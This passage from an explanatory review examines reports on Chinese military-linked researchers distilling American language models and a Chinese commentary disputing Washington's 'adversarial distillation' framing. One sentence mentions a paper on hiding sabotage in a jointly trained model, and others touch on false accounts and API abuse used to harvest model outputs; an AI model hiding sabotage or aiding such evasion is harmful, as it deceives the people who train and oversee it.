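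Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* offers more direct evidence from dozens of Chinese papers. In one, members of a military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarize computer code and found no significant difference in quality. In another, researchers working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police used an OpenAI model to improve their own. Researchers at a university with roots in the arms industry distilled Claude into a tool they proposed for monitoring social media.

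These papers show that people linked to the Chinese armed forces have distilled American models themselves. The work involves small, specialized tools, for which distillation works best. Cheung acknowledges that the experiments mostly concern models from 2023 and 2024, but he reasonably warns that published work may understate what the military can do now. He thinks Western models play an important but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

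Some of his examples are weaker than they appear. He cites one paper as a case of researchers trying to hide a model's origins, but its title and his own footnote describe a way of hiding sabotage in a model that several parties train together. He also treats Chinese models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT as support for Bessent's claim about watermarks, but a model misidentifying itself is weak evidence of distillation.

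Closing American APIs to the Chinese military would still be worthwhile, but it wouldn't end this kind of work. Cheung found that most of the research on public security distilled Chinese models, which anyone in China can download. American measures can keep new abilities from reaching those models but can't remove what they have already learned.

### The Chinese critique

Chinese scholars object to Washington's description of distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the technique is common and that American researchers used it openly. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early chatbots, were trained on the output of GPT models. The commentary says that Washington calls the same practice theft and a threat to national security when Chinese companies use it. It attributes the change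 to American companies' fear that cheap rivals will undercut their enormous investments, and to the government's use of vague language to turn a technical question into a political one.

The charge of a double standard has some merit. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* recounts Elon Musk's 2026 testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and no agency issued an advisory about it. Lambert also wants officials to talk about jailbreaking and API abuse rather than "distillation attacks," a term he fears will make ordinary research look criminal.

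But the commentary says little about the false accounts, which are the main difference between these campaigns and Alpaca. It gives Cursor's Composer 2 as an example of an American company distilling a Chinese model, when Cursor built it on the published weights of Kimi K2.5. It also accuses the White House of treating the use of model outputs as theft, although Kratsios defended legitimate distillation in the same memorandum.

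The commentary's technical argument is stronger. It points out that a developer can't copy a network's architecture or efficiency from a model's answers, and that DeepSeek has published original work on both, such as multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. The commentary concludes that Washington overestimates what distillation contributes.

Even so, the authors expect a crackdown to hurt at first, by raising costs late in training and leaving developers short of high-quality synthetic data. They think Chinese companies would then speed up their own research. Kevin Xu, an American investor whom Lambert quotes, similarly thinks that laboratories which rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, so cutting them off could give the United States a short-term advantage but China a stronger industry later.
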